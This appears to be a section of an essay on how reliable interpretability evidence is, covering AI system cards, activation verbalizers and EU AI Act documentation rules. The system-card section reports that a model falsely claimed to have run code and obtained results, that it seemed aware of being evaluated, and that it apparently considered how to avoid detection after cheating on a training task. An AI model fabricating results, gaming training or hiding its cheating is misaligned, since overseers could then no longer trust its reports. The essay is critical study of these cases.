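Lan and colleagues propose a permanent public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and where others can comment or continue the work at any time. They were motivated by two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how neural networks carry out group operations from abstract algebra. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly. Contributors to the platform would also build up a public record of their reviews and small corrections, since such work currently does little for a career.

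The platform would also track what each claim depends on. If an assumption behind a claim turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people who follow it. This could help with verbalizers, where one flaw in a widely used NLA might affect dozens of findings. Lan and colleagues suggest using AI agents to trace these dependencies, with humans checking the output.

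So far this is a plan, and by its own account it depends on active users it doesn't yet have. The need for it is easier to establish. Jakkli and colleagues published their mostly negative results on activation oracles as a post. Someone who reads only the papers about a method could easily miss such results.

### Safety assessments

A system card is a developer's report on the abilities and risks of a new model. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards include readings of activations. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experiments with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. The audit of that model also used NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA findings with other methods.

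*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, reports that the April card for Claude Mythos Preview used sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbalizer. It warns that the verbalizer may confabulate, but adds that "consistent mentions of a concept across positions are treated as solid evidence". Repetition helps, but all the mentions come from one verbalizer and one conversation, so a single systematic error could produce them all.

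#### What the September card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a more developed procedure, which Anthropic had also used for Claude Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript and uses an NLA to look for places where the model's internal representations differ from or go beyond what the model wrote. Anthropic applied this to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and humans reviewed them.

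One pattern is "fabrication awareness". In a chat where the model had no tools for running code, it wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's explanations at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Another pattern is behaving as if a hidden grader were present. In a conversation spanning many simulated months, the model responded well to a user who had become dependent on it. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but one NLA explanation described "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

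The card's section on these analyses doesn't compare them with what can be inferred from the transcript alone, and both examples need that comparison. Anyone who knows that the model couldn't run code can tell from the transcript that it invented the result. The NLA's explanations might come from the same inference, based on whatever context it recovers. The card's more interesting claim is that the model knew it was inventing the result. Anthropic could test that by comparing these explanations with ones from sessions where the model reported a false result by mistake.

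Researchers can check the NLA's description of the emotional support conversation by running the NLA on real conversations of the same kind. If it often describes those as synthetic too, its description here is weak evidence. A reader who saw only the text might also find a conversation spanning many simulated months suspicious.

An investigator told to find discrepancies can look at many tokens in many transcripts, which creates a multiple-comparisons problem. Anthropic's section doesn't say how many the investigator examined. It appropriately presents the cases as interesting examples and doesn't estimate how common they are, since the cases alone can't show that.

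Anthropic concludes that none of these patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. The NLA can offer only limited support for this conclusion, because verbalizers can miss information that is present, as in Denamganaï's hint experiment. But the card also draws on about 4,100 automated investigations of the model's behaviour and on monitoring of its use inside the company.

#### How much weight should these readings carry?

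In the CHIVE study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme found that no tool predicted the effects of prompt edits better than the transcript alone. They say the results neither validate nor invalidate the use of such tools' readings in Anthropic's system cards. They still consider the tools valuable, because the tools provide evidence about internal states that other methods can't obtain. But until the tools do better on tests like theirs, the researchers think that causal claims based on the output "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

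They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the interpretability tools added. A tool result that only confirms what the transcript suggests can still be useful, but they recommend that future cards separate findings visible in the transcript from those that only the tools revealed.

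Investigators often take readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. In one of Anthropic's best-known examples, the company says NLAs showed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it had cheated on a training task. Even if that description is accurate, it doesn't show that the model planned to hide the cheating when it started cheating.

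*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by cheema (2026), explains how the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 turns internal readings into rates. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state to something the model chose or did. For evaluation awareness, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The critique's main complaint is that the card gives little or no information about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

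A score of 6 on the scale also presupposes a causal judgement. If causal statements are as rare in the audit's readings as they were in the NLA's output in CHIVE, the judge model must often be inferring the connection itself. Researchers normally train an NLA for one target model, so the two audits may have used different NLAs. If they did, some of the increase from 35% to 43% could come from the change of verbalizer.

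Anthropic could get a clearer answer by intervening. It could rewrite some of the audit scenarios to look more realistic, or steer the model away from evaluation awareness, and measure how often the model then misbehaves. A system card could then report whether the NLA's output described a graded exercise, whether a text-only reader suspected one, and whether making the scenario more realistic changed the model's behaviour. Outside reviewers especially need this detail because they often have only the card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was and did not evaluate the models directly.

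### Regulation

The EU AI Act, which Mahale quotes as amended in 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

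The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

None of the quoted passages mentions activations or circuits. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic from its design, training data and inputs, although Mahale calls interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the documentation. A rejected job applicant would also learn more from hearing which qualifications counted against them than which layers of the model were involved. The weaknesses of interpretability therefore matter legally mainly when a provider chooses to base part of its filing on the model's internals.

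#### A rule for filing claims

Mahale proposes a test for such claims. It starts from the idea that two competent auditors with the same system and the same tools should reach the same conclusion. The provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and runs the analysis with all the combinations. A published program, which must not be a language model, turns each result into a claim. The provider may file the most common claim at tolerance α if

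π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of the analyses that produce that claim. The provider also reports how often two analyses disagree and how many produced no usable result.

In Mahale's study of 15,840 combinations of settings, the most common version of the claim appeared in only 41.1% of the analyses (π*). Even the loosest of his registered tolerances (5%, 10% and 20%) required 80%. Vaguer claims came closer but also failed. The best result was 72.9%, for the least detailed claim addressed to an affected person, which had only two possible versions.

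Standardizing a single setting would not have been enough, and regulators could easily choose the wrong one. The method of switching components off and the source of the replacement activations together explained most of the variation in circuit size. The measure of success explained less than 1% of that variation but influenced the final claim the most.

The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But if a claim just met the 80% requirement, two analyses chosen at random would still give different claims between 32% and 36% of the time, depending on how the other 20% were divided. At the strictest tolerance, the figure would be about 10%.

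The rule's larger weakness is that it measures agreement, which doesn't require a claim to be true or informative. In Mahale's data, a provider who found a reason to consider only circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections would have passed with 100% agreement, but so would random circuits of the same sizes. A filing therefore also needs a null condition, such as the same analysis on random circuits or a randomized network.

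A provider could also apply the rule to verbalizers. Three verbalizers, four layers and five wordings of a question make 60 analyses, and at a tolerance of 20%, at least 48 would have to give the same answer. The provider would also need a text-only reader, because a prompt that makes the answer obvious could be enough to make all 60 agree.

#### One small model and one task

Mahale acknowledges that his study covers one model and one task and shows nothing about larger systems. GPT-2 small choosing between two names is very different from a commercial system that assesses loan applications. A larger model has more components, so analyses have more ways to disagree, but he doesn't think it's obvious which way the result would change. His registered replication uses the same task with another small model, Pythia-160M. If it succeeds, it would show that the result isn't peculiar to GPT-2, but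 not whether it holds for larger models.

This objection rules out any general claim that circuit evidence is too unstable to file. It is weaker against the rule, because each provider would measure π* on its own system. The amount of work required is a more serious obstacle. Mahale says the measurement takes little work compared with the analyses themselves, but a provider that would otherwise run one analysis would have to run the whole set. His study took 1,320 runs of circuit discovery on a very small model.

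Someone also has to decide which settings are defensible, and providers who draw up the list themselves can leave out analyses that contradict their results. The guidelines proposed by Lan and colleagues could provide an independent list. Each guideline would have its own page, where researchers would debate it and link to experiments for and against it, and professional auditors could consult the arguments. The initial examples are basic: running the method on null baselines, testing it on new data, reporting negative cases, and following up correlations with interventions.

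Biologists set a similar standard in 2001, when they agreed on the minimum information a report must contain for others to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues likewise want minimal requirements that leave room for new methods, and they warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality. They also say an auditing system should be tested and refined in practice before anyone relies on it. They leave open who would govern it, how regulators would enforce it, and how anyone could check the largest models, which cost too much to test exhaustively.
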